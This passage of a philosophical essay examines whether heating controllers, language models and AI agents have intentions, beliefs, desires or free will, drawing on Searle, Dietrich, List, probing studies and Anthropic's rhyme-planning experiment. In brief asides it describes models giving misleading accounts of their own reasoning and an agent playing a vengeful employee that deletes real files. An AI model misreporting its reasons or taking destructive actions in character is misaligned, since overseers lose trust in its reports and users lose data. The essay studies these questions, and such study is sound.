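In another case, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him, since it stopped helping once he already knew. Ward and colleagues suggest two explanations for the refusal. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, much as Louis failed to recognise his uncle. Or it may have recognised them all along, but the extra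 sentence made it give more weight to avoiding harm. In that case, it might really have intended to teach him.

The underlying problem is that telling a system that an outcome has already happened can also change other things. The testers also have to decide how different two answers must be to count as a change of policy, and they can't check every possible combination of outcomes.

A further worry about the tests on GPT-4 is that a fixed rule can give different outputs when its inputs change. A thermostat that stops heating when someone else has warmed the room is still following the same rule. If we count any change of output as a change of policy, the thermostat passes the test for intending to warm the room. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their behavioural definition covers a very broad range of systems, and they recommend using it for those that behave most like rational agents.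 GPT-4's behaviour in the monkey test is much better evidence that it behaves like a rational agent than a single changed answer is, because in that test it pursued one result as a step towards another.

### Searle's gap

Even if a machine has intentions, it may not choose them. Searle thought that practical reasoning always involves conflicting desires. He might want to go to Paris and decide to fly, although he also wants to save money, avoid queues and not eat airline food. He thought that a person who has weighed up her reasons still has to decide what to do. The heating controller also weighs considerations against each other, but the lowest expected cost then determines what it does.

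Searle called what lies between the reasons and the decision "the gap". A review of his book *Rationality in Action* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes three such gaps. A woman wondering whether to quit her job might find the first between her reasons and her decision to resign, the second between deciding and starting to write her resignation letter, and the third between starting the letter and finishing it. Searle said that at each stage people do not normally experience what has gone before as enough to cause what comes next, and that a reason becomes effective only because the agent chooses to act on it.

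Searle thought that anyone could observe this in their own experience. When you walk across a room, you sense throughout that you could be doing something else, even if someone is pointing a gun at you. You don't have this sense when someone makes you move by stimulating your motor cortex, because you experience the movement as something that happens to you.

His further evidence was weakness of will, which he said was "as common as wine in France". A man decides that he ought to stop at one glass and then pours another. If his judgment had been enough to cause his action, he would have stopped.

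This shows that a judgment about what is best is not always enough to cause an action, but other causes may still be enough. In the controller whose clock turns on the heater regardless of its calculations, the clock and the wiring are together enough to cause the action. Something similar might be true of the man and his second glass.

Douglass, in another review of the book, doubts that anyone can experience a lack of sufficient causes. Nobody experiences the presence of sufficient causes either, since we infer it from a theory. When people have to decide, they may notice only that they have to decide, or some nervousness about it. The review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews argues that the full set of causes can sometimes be sufficient. If a man intends to air a room and nothing interferes, his intention and his other attitudes might be enough to make him open the window.

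Searle admitted that the gap might be an illusion. According to Times Higher Education's *Can rationality be kicked into a gap?* (2002), he accepted that the state of the brain at any moment completely determines the state of the mind at that moment. But he suggested that the brain's state at one time might not be enough to determine its state later, and that a conscious self chooses among its reasons in between. He did not claim that this solved the problem of free will.

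An engineer could give the heating controller a gap of a sort by adding a random element that overrides its calculations one time in a hundred. The calculations would then no longer fully determine what it did. But this would only make the controller less reliable, and Searle did not want the self's choices to be random. On his view, the controller lacks a conscious self to do the choosing.

### Whether consciousness does the choosing

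Selecting actions may not require consciousness. *A Role for Consciousness in Action Selection* (Bryson, 2012) argues that the main function of consciousness is to help animals learn. In one study, elderly macaques chose between pairs of items as accurately as younger ones, and faster. But when the experimenters changed which choices earned a reward, the elderly monkeys failed to adapt. Bryson suggests that an animal often picks a likely action quickly, then delays acting while it searches for a better one. Skipping this search would save time but make learning harder.

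Bryson thinks this search goes with conscious awareness, though she acknowledges that nobody has yet shown this in the laboratory. If she is right, consciousness affects what an animal does later more than what it does now. A machine could select actions without it, but might benefit from something similar if it had to learn about a changing world with limited resources. Searle could reply that choosing among pairs of items is not much like deciding whether to resign. Her account therefore doesn't refute him, but it offers an alternative to the assumption that making a choice requires consciousness.

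### Dietrich on computing and choosing

Dietrich (1990) argues in *Computationalism* that if thinking is computing, people do not make decisions in the ordinary sense either. His example is deciding whether to work on his paper or watch football. On the ordinary view, he scores the options, sees that his duties outweigh his desire for fun, and then uses his will to choose work, without which he would do neither.

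A computer can act on a plan without a separate act of will. Its program might contain the rule "if duties outweigh the desire for fun, work on the paper; otherwise watch football". Once it has worked out whether duties outweigh the desire for fun, the action follows automatically. Dietrich writes, "Humans do not choose, they merely compute." He thinks that if people are computational systems, they work in the same way, so there is nothing left for the will to do.

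He also tries to explain why some decisions feel hard. Two goals might interfere with each other. The desire for football might reduce the importance of duty whenever duty is ahead, and duty might regain its importance whenever it falls behind, so the program would loop. After perhaps a million rounds, an emergency routine might toss a coin. From the inside, this could seem like agonising over the decision and finally exercising one's will.

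Dietrich holds that humans and computers both have intentional states and that neither makes decisions. Many people think instead that humans have intentional states and computers don't, but that both make decisions. Dietrich ascribes intentional states to anything whose behaviour we explain as computation, including thermostats.

Dietrich's argument depends on what he means by a decision. If deciding requires a separate act of will after the options have been compared, then nothing that merely computes can decide. But one could equally say that the comparison and what follows from it *are* the decision, and that he has described how people make decisions instead of showing that they don't. His rule also obscures a distinction that matters for machines. A thermostat and a controller with a lookup table both follow an "if" rule, but neither compares plans as the heating controller does. Even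 if Dietrich is right that nobody has a will, only some systems select among plans.

Dietrich anticipated that critics would treat this as another argument for determinism and respond with an argument for free will. He replied that the aim is to explain human thought scientifically, and that we should do so without the will if we can. That is reasonable, but, as he recognised, it makes his conclusion conditional on computationalism, which might turn out to be false.

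### List's three conditions

The philosopher Christian List accepts much of the same picture of machines and draws nearly the opposite conclusion. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, proposes that something has free will if and only if it meets three conditions:

- it is an intentional agent, which pursues goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires;
- it has alternative possibilities, meaning different things it could do;
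- it has causal control, meaning that its intentional states make the difference to what it does.

To find out whether a system meets the conditions for agency, List looks for the best explanation of its behaviour. Like Dennett, he asks whether treating the system as an agent helps to explain what it does. He regards a successful explanation of this kind as evidence that the system is an agent, whereas Dennett, in some of his writings, regards it as what makes the system an agent.

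List explains causal control with the example of raising an arm to vote. The voter's intention makes the difference if he would have raised his arm in similar circumstances with that intention, but wouldn't have raised it without it. A detailed description of his brain would explain the vote less well, because many slightly different brain states would have led to the same vote. The heating controller meets this test fairly well, since changing the stored cost of the pump can change its choice, while changing the charge in a single transistor will usually make no difference.

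It is harder to show that the controller has alternative possibilities, because its program and present state together determine what it will do next. List answers that what is possible depends on the level of description. A description of an agent's beliefs and goals leaves out most of the physical details, so it may be compatible with several actions even if the physical details are compatible with only one.

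If we describe the controller as expecting about a 60 per cent chance of sun, we can't tell whether it will choose the pump or the blinds, because that depends on the exact number it stores. The pump has an expected cost of 40. If the stored number is 0.59, the blinds have an expected cost of 41, so the controller chooses the pump. If it is 0.61, the blinds have an expected cost of 39, so the controller chooses them.

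One could object that the options only look open because the description leaves something out. List would reply that the right description is the one that best explains the system, which for people is usually the one in terms of beliefs, goals and options. This reply is much weaker for the heating controller, because the exact number is easy to find and explains its behaviour better.

List reaches a similar conclusion about simple machines. We can describe a chess computer as choosing the legal move with the highest score, but we can also describe it, without mentioning choice, as a device that moves from each position to a fixed next position. Since the second description explains what the computer does, he sees no need to ascribe free will to it, or to a thermostat. He adds in a note that if we have to mention the computer's goal to say what the next position will be, we may not have removed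 choice from the explanation. This seems right, and it makes the chess computer a less clear case than the thermostat. The case for free will would be stronger for a system so complex that we could not explain it without treating it as an agent.

List also answers some other objections:

- **Predictability.** He doesn't like alcohol, so his friends can predict that he will order a soft drink. He still chooses it.
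- **Waiting for instructions.** Many AI systems act only when someone prompts them, but they might still choose while they are active, as a hibernating animal does when it is awake.
- **Consciousness.** Free will concerns how we explain what a system does, while consciousness concerns what it is like to be that system. List thinks that in principle either could exist without the other.
- **Responsibility.** An agent also needs to be able to think about morality before anyone can hold it morally responsible. An ape may have free will without this ability.

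He does not claim that any existing AI system has free will.

### Objections to machines and objections to everyone

These disagreements can be sorted by whether an objection to a machine's choosing also applies to people. The objection from determinism does. If the heating controller makes no choice because its earlier states settle what it will do, then a woman whose earlier brain states settle what she will do makes no choice either. In *Minds Brains and Science*, Searle found no room for free will in physics, but he thought that people cannot help acting as though they are free. If true, his later suggestion about the brain would distinguish people from the controller.

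Searle and List also disagree about what it means to say that someone could have done otherwise. Searle asked whether the person could have done so if *all* other conditions had been the same, whereas List holds only the person's beliefs, goals and other high-level states fixed. List mentions a survey in which almost 60 per cent of professional philosophers thought that free will is compatible with determinism, so the question is disputed even for people. Dietrich's denial that the will has any work to do also applies to everyone.

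A more complicated objection is that someone else supplied the machine's goal. People don't choose their upbringing, and List doesn't think that free will requires them to. But the owner of the heating controller can change how much weight it gives to being late by typing in a new number, and nobody can do that to a friend. Searle discussed a man who crawls on the floor because of a hypnotist's suggestion and explains that he is interested in floor coverings. We doubt that he is free partly because he doesn't know the real reason he is crawling. The controller's case is somewhat different, because it does compare its plans using the goal its owner gave it.

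We normally assume that other people have consciousness and original intentionality, so questions about both arise particularly about machines. Searle said that nobody would call a robot free if they believed it was totally unconscious, however unpredictable it was. If they became convinced that it was conscious in the way we are, he thought that whether it was free would at least be an open question. List thinks that even an unconscious robot could have free will, if we could explain its behaviour only by treating it as an agent that chooses.

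## Language models and AI agents

An engineer knows which number stores a heating controller's goal because she put it there. If a language model has belief-like or desire-like states, they were produced by training rather than written in by an engineer, so researchers have to find them and work out what they do. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes a debate over whether the models' success comes from humanlike cognitive capacities or from shallow pattern matching.

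### From predicting words to carrying out tasks

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next word in a text. (Strictly, it works with "tokens", which may be parts of words.) After "The cat sat on the", "mat" should get a high probability and "aardvark" a low one. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, explain that the model turns each word into a long list of numbers and updates these lists through many layers of calculation, so the list for "sat" can come to reflect that a cat did the sitting. These temporary numbers are the model's activations. Its weights, which stay fixed while it runs, determine how it calculates them.

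Training usually has two phases. Engineers first give the model the beginnings of existing passages and adjust its weights to make the actual next word more probable. Then people or other AI systems rate the model's answers, and engineers adjust the weights again to make highly rated answers more likely. To produce text, software picks a probable next word, adds it to the passage and runs the model again.

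An AI agent is a language model inside a program that acts on the model's output. If the model writes a command to search the web, run code or send an email, the program carries out the command and adds the result to what the model reads next. This cycle repeats until the agent finishes the task or somebody stops it. The program may also save notes so that the agent can use what it found out on earlier days.

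Agents can now do long pieces of work. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, grades tasks by how long they take people. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the length of the tasks the best models could complete doubled every four months in METR's original results. METR has since added much longer tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities relevant to AI research are still improving fast. Agents do less well where success is a matter of judgment. According to Newsroom America, models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

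Success also depends on the kind of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents complete 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent seven months earlier. In a breakdown by type of task, the agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 35 per cent at launching them.

No table of ready-made answers could cover hours of varied research work, so agents must work out at least some of what to do as they go. But this doesn't show which states keep an agent working on its task. They might be patterns in its activations, sentences in its notes, or instructions that a user typed.

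### Looking for beliefs

We can find out which of two claims a person thinks more likely by offering her a dollar if the one she picks is true. Herrmann and Levinstein (2025), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that this won't work with a language model, which can't receive the dollar and might not care about it. But researchers can read every number inside a model, change any of them, and run it again from the same starting point, which nobody can do with a person. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore recommend looking inside the model for a representation of truth, something that marks sentences as true or false and helps determine what the model writes.

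They propose four conditions that such a representation should meet, each of which is a matter of degree. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, summarise them roughly as follows:

- **Accuracy:** it is correct about matters on which we would expect the system to be right.
- **Coherence:** it fits with the system's other beliefs, so that it doesn't mark both a sentence and its negation as true.
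- **Uniformity:** it occurs across different subjects.
- **Use:** it guides what the system does.

Accuracy is roughly the standard for the detective's list. Use matters because a model's activations may carry information that does not affect its output, much as a tree's rings carry information about past summers that does not affect the tree.

Engineers train models to predict words, not to track the truth, but Herrmann and Levinstein argue that this doesn't make the search pointless, because a system's training goal doesn't settle how the system achieves it. Evolution favoured whatever passed on our ancestors' genes, and people came to track the truth about many things in the process. Similarly, having some of the facts makes it easier to predict how an encyclopedia article will continue.

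The usual tool for finding such representations is a "probe", a small separate program that learns to predict something from a model's activations without access to the text. In an experiment that Goldstein and Levinstein use as a case study, researchers trained a language model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. It learned to produce legal moves, although nobody had given it the rules or a board. Probes could then predict from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent.

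A representation of truth has been harder to find than one of an Othello board. Researchers trained probes on a model's activations for statements labelled true or false, such as "China is bigger than the Vatican" (true) and "Russia is smaller than Hungary" (false). In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann took probes trained on affirmative statements and tested them on negated ones. Friedman and Duede report that the earlier success did not carry over, so the probes were not detecting truth in general. A probe that detected only whether words tend to go together would accept both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France".

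This could happen even if the model did represent truth. Friedman and Duede describe later work by Bürger and colleagues, who found that activations vary with truth along two directions. One direction, *g*, works the same way for all statements, while the other, *h*, reverses when the statement is negative. Suppose, to simplify, that *g* and *h* are at right angles and that the activations are at these points:

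| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | *g* + *h* | −*g* − *h* |
| Negated | *g* − *h* | −*g* + *h* |

A probe that has learned only from affirmative statements can do very well by measuring how far an activation lies along *g* + *h*. For a true negated statement, the result is

(*g* + *h*) · (*g* − *h*) = |*g*|² − |*h*|².

This is zero if *g* and *h* are equally long, so the probe cannot classify the statement. If *h* is longer, the result is negative, and the probe labels a true statement false. A probe that measured along *g* alone would get |*g*|² for every true statement and −|*g*|² for every false one. The failure on negated sentences is therefore a good reason to distrust those probes, but it is weak evidence that there was nothing for them to find.

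Researchers can test whether a model uses an internal representation by changing its activations. In the AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *Do Language Models Have Intentions?*, the philosopher Iwan Williams describes experiments that pushed a model's internal state towards the region for false statements. The model then responded as if it believed that Paris was not the capital of France.

Even a probe that handles negation might be detecting something that merely accompanies truth, such as "being widely believed by experts", a possibility Friedman and Duede mention. Testing the probe on statements that experts get wrong would distinguish the two, but the people who label the statements have to rely on experts too. The network that recognised cows raised the same problem, since it might have been detecting whatever people would label a cow.

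Friedman and Duede also ask whether a model *believes* what it marks as true or only *accepts* it, a distinction they take from Bratman. A woman packing for a picnic may accept that it will rain, and bring a tarpaulin, while believing that it probably won't. What she accepts can depend on how bad it would be to get wet, but her belief should depend only on the evidence. Friedman and Duede doubt that probes can detect this difference and conclude that we need to observe a system in many different situations. But we could run a probe in many different situations too. Researchers could tell a model that a mistake would lose someone a penny, or that it would kill someone, and check whether its internal marker for the same statement changed. Friedman and Duede call designing suitable data for this a research task in itself. That seems right, but it is a limitation of the experiments so far rather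 than of examining a model's internals.

Goldstein and Levinstein ask the broader question of whether anything in a model represents the world. They gather conditions from rival theories of representation and argue that language models meet all of them. A model's activations carry information, for example, and affect what it writes. Models' representations of colours and directions mirror the structure of the relations between actual colours and directions. Goldstein and Levinstein also think that training is enough like evolution to satisfy theories such as Millikan's.

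They are more cautious about whether models have beliefs and desires, because nearly every theory ties these to dispositions to act as well as to representations. A model's output might not be stable enough for goals to be the best explanation of it. They think a model's behaviour in games suggests the planning that beliefs and desires require, but is not decisive evidence of it.

### A rhyme chosen in advance

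A rhyming couplet provides some of the clearest evidence that a model can represent what it is going to write. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues studied Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

That second line had to rhyme with "grab it" and make sense after the first. Anthropic says its researchers had guessed that the model wrote word by word without much forethought. To test this, they replaced parts of the model with a simpler network that imitates those parts using far fewer activations. People can often recognise what this network's "features" stand for. A feature for "rabbit" was active at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second.

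That alone would not show that the feature had any effect, so the researchers intervened. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* reports that when they suppressed a feature for words that rhyme with "it", the line ended with "jaguar", which makes sense but doesn't rhyme. When they left that feature alone and suppressed "rabbit", the line ended with "habit", which rhymes. Williams adds that the "rabbit" feature also influenced the words in between, as one would expect if the model was writing towards a chosen ending.

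This is the same kind of test as changing the stored cost of the heat pump from 40 to 60. It shows that the model had alternatives, and that one of them influenced the line before the model wrote it. It is less clear whether the model compared them as plans, as the heating controller did. The experiment doesn't show that the model worked out how a line ending in "habit" would go and found it worse. The model may have chosen "rabbit" simply because rabbits are associated with carrots.

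### Williams on intention

Williams's *Intention-like representations in language models?* asks how closely states like this resemble human intentions. He doesn't offer a definition of intention, but looks for five features that philosophers associate with it:

- **Directive function:** an intention is supposed to bring about what it represents.
- **Distality:** it can be about something far in the future, such as retiring.
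- **Abstraction:** it can leave details open, like an intention to get a well-paid job.
- **Commitment:** it settles which of several options to pursue, and resists being reopened without good reason.
- **Planning:** it prompts further intentions about how to carry it out and rules out others that conflict with it.

Williams considers "function vectors" as well as output features like the one for "rabbit". If a prompt contains the pairs "rich, poor" and "young, old" followed by "up", a model will usually answer "down". Researchers found a pattern of activations that helps to produce opposites in such cases. When they inserted it while a model was processing the word "common" with no examples, the model produced "rare". A different vector produces Spanish translations. These vectors are fairly abstract, because they represent a kind of task rather than a particular answer.

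Both candidates seem to have a directive function, because activating them makes the model do what they represent. But in the couplet, the same feature can apparently work like the detective's list when the model processes a finished poem and like the shopping list when it writes one. Suppose the model is processing a finished poem by someone else, as in the first phase of training, and "rabbit" becomes active at the end of the first line. If the poet wrote "habit", the model's state was wrong, and training will adjust its weights accordingly. When the model is writing, there is no finished line for the state to match, and the state helps to produce a line that matches it.

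Williams has related doubts. While a model processes a prompt, its features aren't yet producing any words, so they may only be descriptive. If engineers have trained a model only to predict existing text, its ability to direct writing may be a side effect rather than something training selected for. On theories like Millikan's, it would then lack a directive *proper* function. The case for one is stronger after the second phase of training, in which people or other systems rate text the model itself has written.

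Williams finds the evidence for planning fairly strong, at least in the couplet. The rhyming feature activates suitable endings, and the ending then constrains the words that lead to it. The evidence for commitment is the weakest. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" are active at the same time and both influence what the model writes. Because the software picks words partly at random, the same prompt might lead to "rabbit" on most runs and to "habit" on a few. This is more like having conflicting desires, as the woman in bed does when she wants her door both shut and open, than like having an intention.

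Friedman and Duede reply that people often keep a Plan B in mind, and that it can affect how they carry out Plan A. Someone driving to a restaurant that might be full, for example, could choose a road that passes another restaurant. This is true, but the driver has still settled on the first restaurant, and she won't stop at the other unless something goes wrong. The model, by contrast, may end its line with "habit" even when nothing has gone wrong with "rabbit".

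A better reply might be that the commitment comes from the text. Once the model has written "His hunger was like a starving", it can't delete those words, and they rule out most ways of ending the line. Unlike an intention, though, the words limit the ending only after the model has written them.

*Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) raises a more general doubt about commitment. Forming an intention closes off options, possibly including the best one. Training with rewards, by contrast, pushes a chatbot towards approximately the best choice, and it isn't clear that choosing in this way commits it to anything. This doubt seems reasonable for a chatbot choosing its next word, but it is weaker for an agent that works for hours, which has much to gain from not reconsidering every step.

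Another question is whether a model can tell what it was going to do. Searle's man on his way to Hyde Park knows where he is going without watching himself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* reports experiments in which researchers inserted a representation of a known concept into a model's activations and asked the model about its internal state. Sometimes the model detected and named the concept. Models also showed some ability to recall earlier internal representations and distinguish them from text they had been given. This is more than a thermostat has, though still far from the man's easy knowledge of where he is going.

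In the abstract on PhilPeople, Williams concludes that models have representations that are intention-like in many respects but differ from human intentions in important ways. He thinks there may be no clear yes-or-no answer. In *Artificial Artists and their Intentions*, he and several colleagues go a little further, arguing that three kinds of intention that philosophers have thought necessary for making art may all arise in at least some AI models.

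### Goals in an agent's notes

Agents can have something that Williams's candidates lack, which is a plan that stays put. Suppose an agent has to get its user to Leeds by ten. Its notes might say:

- Goal: arrive in Leeds by 10:00.
- The 07:40 train is full.
- Plan: book the 07:15.

A reader would naturally treat the second line of the agent's notes as belief-like and the others as desire-like or plan-like. The plan will still be in the notes after the agent has spent an hour comparing hotels, so the agent can check new options against it. The plan works much like the list of intentions in Rao and Georgeff's belief-desire-intention architecture, except that it is written in English.

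Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini have argued that language agents can have desires. Friedman and Duede report that the pair look for states that can be satisfied or unsatisfied, have causal powers, and largely obey the generalisations of common-sense psychology. The main generalisation is that an agent with a desire tends to act in ways that would fulfil it if the agent's beliefs were true. If we changed the second note to say that the 07:40 had seats and would arrive at 09:50, and the agent then booked it, the notes would be partly causing its choice. If we changed the goal to noon and it booked a later train, that would be even better evidence.

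Searle would object that the sentences have only derived intentionality, since they get their meaning from English speakers. That is true of the written words, but a person's shopping list also has derived intentionality, and nobody doubts that the shopper intends to buy butter. Whether the agent has an intention depends on whether something in it, together with the sentences, has the right role.

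A bigger problem is that the notes may not guide what the agent does. Friedman and Duede mention evidence that models' accounts of their own work are often misleading, and Herrmann and Levinstein warn that a model recommending job candidates might give reasons for its choices that have little to do with how it made them. An agent could write "book the 07:15 because it is cheapest" when it would have booked the first train in the list whatever the price. Editing the notes and checking whether the agent's behaviour changes is therefore more informative than reading them.

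Some theories of desire require more than a tendency to act. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, who also think that language models have desires, list features typical of desiring and hold that a system needs enough of them, though not necessarily all. According to Friedman and Duede, these features include acting to get the thing desired, attending to information about it, and being pleased when it seems to happen. The agent clearly has the first and arguably the second, but there is little reason to think it would be pleased to reach Leeds. The account doesn't specify exactly how many features are enough, so it can't settle on its own whether the agent wants to get there.

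Researchers have also looked for signs of a goal inside an agent. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had an agent find its way across a grid to a goal square, and compared its moves with the best possible ones. They also used probes to try to reconstruct the grid from the agent's activations. A linear probe got about 39 per cent of the grid right, and a more flexible one about 70 per cent. The probes recovered the positions of the agent and the goal coarsely but consistently.

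A representation of *where* the goal square is has the mind-to-world direction of fit, so finding one is not finding a desire. If the square is in the top corner and the agent represents it at the bottom, the agent has made a mistake. Someone who wanted to avoid the square would need the same information. To find a desire-like state, one would look for something that, when changed, sent the agent to a different kind of square while its map stayed the same.

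Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that anyone can measure such goals objectively. They criticise a definition under which a system pursues a goal to the extent that we can predict its choices by assuming it is trying to achieve that goal as well as possible. In a maze with no cheese, for example, every route is equally good for a mouse looking for cheese, so we can't distinguish it from a mouse wandering at random.

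Even if the mouse finds some cheese, it might have wanted that particular piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Rajcic and Søgaard think we could keep adding such details indefinitely. A second mouse makes the problem harder, because each mouse's best move may then depend on what it expects the other to do, and the calculations soon become unmanageable.

These difficulties don't seem to show that there is no fact about what the mouse wants. Putting cheese in the maze solves the first problem, and swapping the cheese for bread would rule out some of the remaining possibilities. Some would always be left, as they were for the rat that pressed a bar for food. It may be indeterminate whether the mouse wants cheddar in particular, yet clear that it wants food and not the exit. Similarly, an agent's goal could be definite enough to explain why it books trains to Leeds without being definite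 in every detail.

### Why behaviour still matters

Friedman and Duede mainly argue that researchers can't identify beliefs, desires or intentions from internal evidence without substantial evidence about behaviour. They borrow an argument from neuroscience that nobody would discover flight by studying an ostrich feather in isolation. Researchers had to see birds flap their wings and stay up before they could understand what feathers contribute.

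Their other example is weakly electric fish, which sense objects in the dark by producing an electric field. Researchers had studied the fish by applying electrical signals to the whole body. When they watched the fish hunting, they realised that such signals mostly came from other fish, while prey produced much narrower ones. Using narrow signals, they found a filtering mechanism that the earlier experiments would have missed.

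Friedman and Duede treat the conversation as a language model's natural environment. They suggest varying the model's training, standing instructions, prompts and tools, and how much of the earlier conversation it can still use. A state that looks like a commitment when the model writes one rhyming couplet might disappear when it has a different task or can revise its work.

They are right that a single experiment is a weak basis for calling something an intention. Even interpreting the "rabbit" feature depended on knowing that couplets rhyme. But they also suggest that scientists can answer many practical questions while largely avoiding whether models have mental states. That may be a sensible way to decide when to trust a model, but it leaves open whether anything in the model has a direction of fit.

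Behaviour alone can also mislead. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) examined models that respond to what a message literally says and miss what the sender wanted. Across six models from four families, probes detected a representation of the sender's intent in the activations, even when the message never stated it. The models differed in whether they acted on that representation. An observer who saw only the replies might therefore have concluded that some of the models had missed the point, and the probe results alone might have led the observer to expect all of them to be helpful.

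### Whether a chatbot means what it writes

*The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* argues that language models' output has no meaning at all, based on the role of intentions in ordinary speech. When a woman says "A bat is stuck in the window", "bat" could refer to an animal or a piece of sports equipment, and her intention seems to settle which. If a language model has no suitable intention, nothing settles what "bat" means in its output. The paper extends this reasoning to words that aren't ambiguous.

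Context is usually only evidence of what a human speaker meant. If the conversation has been about cricket, the bat is probably wooden, but she could have been talking about an animal all along. A model's internal states are a better candidate than context for settling what it means by "bat". Suppose its activations differ depending on which kind of bat a passage is about, and changing them makes it go on to describe the animal instead of the cricket bat. Those activations would then settle the meaning in roughly the way an intention does, even if they lacked the commitment that Williams was looking for.

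Many philosophers in the tradition of Paul Grice would also require a speaker to intend to change what her hearer thinks, and to intend that this happen through the hearer's recognising that intention. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* calls this sort of requirement a very high bar. It says it is hard to show that today's chatbots have intentions with such specific contents, but holds that their output is meaningful anyway. If that is right, meaning something by a word doesn't require the full Gricean intention.

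According to slides from Sorbonne Université, Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald found a problem for the view that a model's words get their meaning only from the human text it learned from, as a photocopy's words get theirs from the original. A model can draw a picture, invent a name for one of the creatures in it, and go on to describe that creature. Nobody had used the name for that creature before, so the training text can't be what makes the name refer to it.

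The slides discuss who, other than the model, might give a name in its output its meaning. The company that made the model may have intended its output to mean something, but if the meaning depended on that intention, the same kind of model built for another purpose would produce meaningless output. The user may have intended the name to refer, but it would still seem to refer if the prompt had been random. Human ratings during training can't be essential, because models trained without them also produce meaningful text. The most promising answer, according to the slides, is that readers supply the meaning, since they can interpret the name whatever its origin. The name would then have only derived intentionality, and Searle would have no reason to object.

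The dispute over whether a chatbot's output is meaningful has limited bearing on whether the chatbot has beliefs. Dogs have beliefs without producing sentences, and a dictionary contains meaningful words but has no beliefs. If a chatbot's output were meaningless, the chatbot would not be telling anyone that Paris is in France, but its activations might still represent that fact.

### Whose goal it is

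A goal in an agent's output might belong to the model, to a character the model is producing, or to the user. These are easy to confuse because a model that predicts text well has to keep track of other people's goals. To continue a murder mystery, for example, it helps to represent what the murderer wants and what he believes about the detective. On one influential view, even a model that only predicts words represents a writer's or character's beliefs and desires to some extent, and these representations help to produce the next word.

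Such a representation is like a belief about the story, because it should match what the murderer wants and is wrong if he turns out to have wanted something else. A novelist represents a murderer's desires in the same way, without wanting to kill anybody. So finding a representation of a goal inside a model does not show that the model has that goal.

Tools make the distinction between a model and its character harder to maintain. A novelist who writes "he deleted the files" deletes nothing, but if an agent playing a vengeful employee writes a command to delete some files, the program will carry it out. The state that represents the character's desire then helps to make the world match it, and so meets a good part of what gives the set point its direction of fit. It would be odd to call the desire merely fictional when it has led to the deletion of real files.

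If a user asks for a train to Leeds, the agent needs a belief-like representation of what the user wants and something that makes it act on that representation. *They Infer What You Meant* shows that a model can have the representation without reliably acting on it.

Experiments could help to show whether a goal belongs to the user, to the character the model is playing, or to the model itself. If a user cancels a trip and the agent stops looking for trains, it was probably pursuing the goal only because the user had it. If it carries on booking, the goal is partly independent of the user. Researchers could then give the model a different character to play, and if the goal disappeared, it would seem to belong to the character. A goal that survived changes of user, character and task would be a good candidate for one of the model's own.

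A short-lived desire is still a desire, as Sue's was for the 49ers to win. In a discussion on the newsletter pauldfr, one participant agrees that personas might drive a model's behaviour, and thinks we shouldn't necessarily look for persistent beliefs and desires in the model itself, but might find them in individual instances of an agent. On this view, a single run of the Leeds agent could want to get its user there by ten, although the underlying model has no such desire before or after the run.
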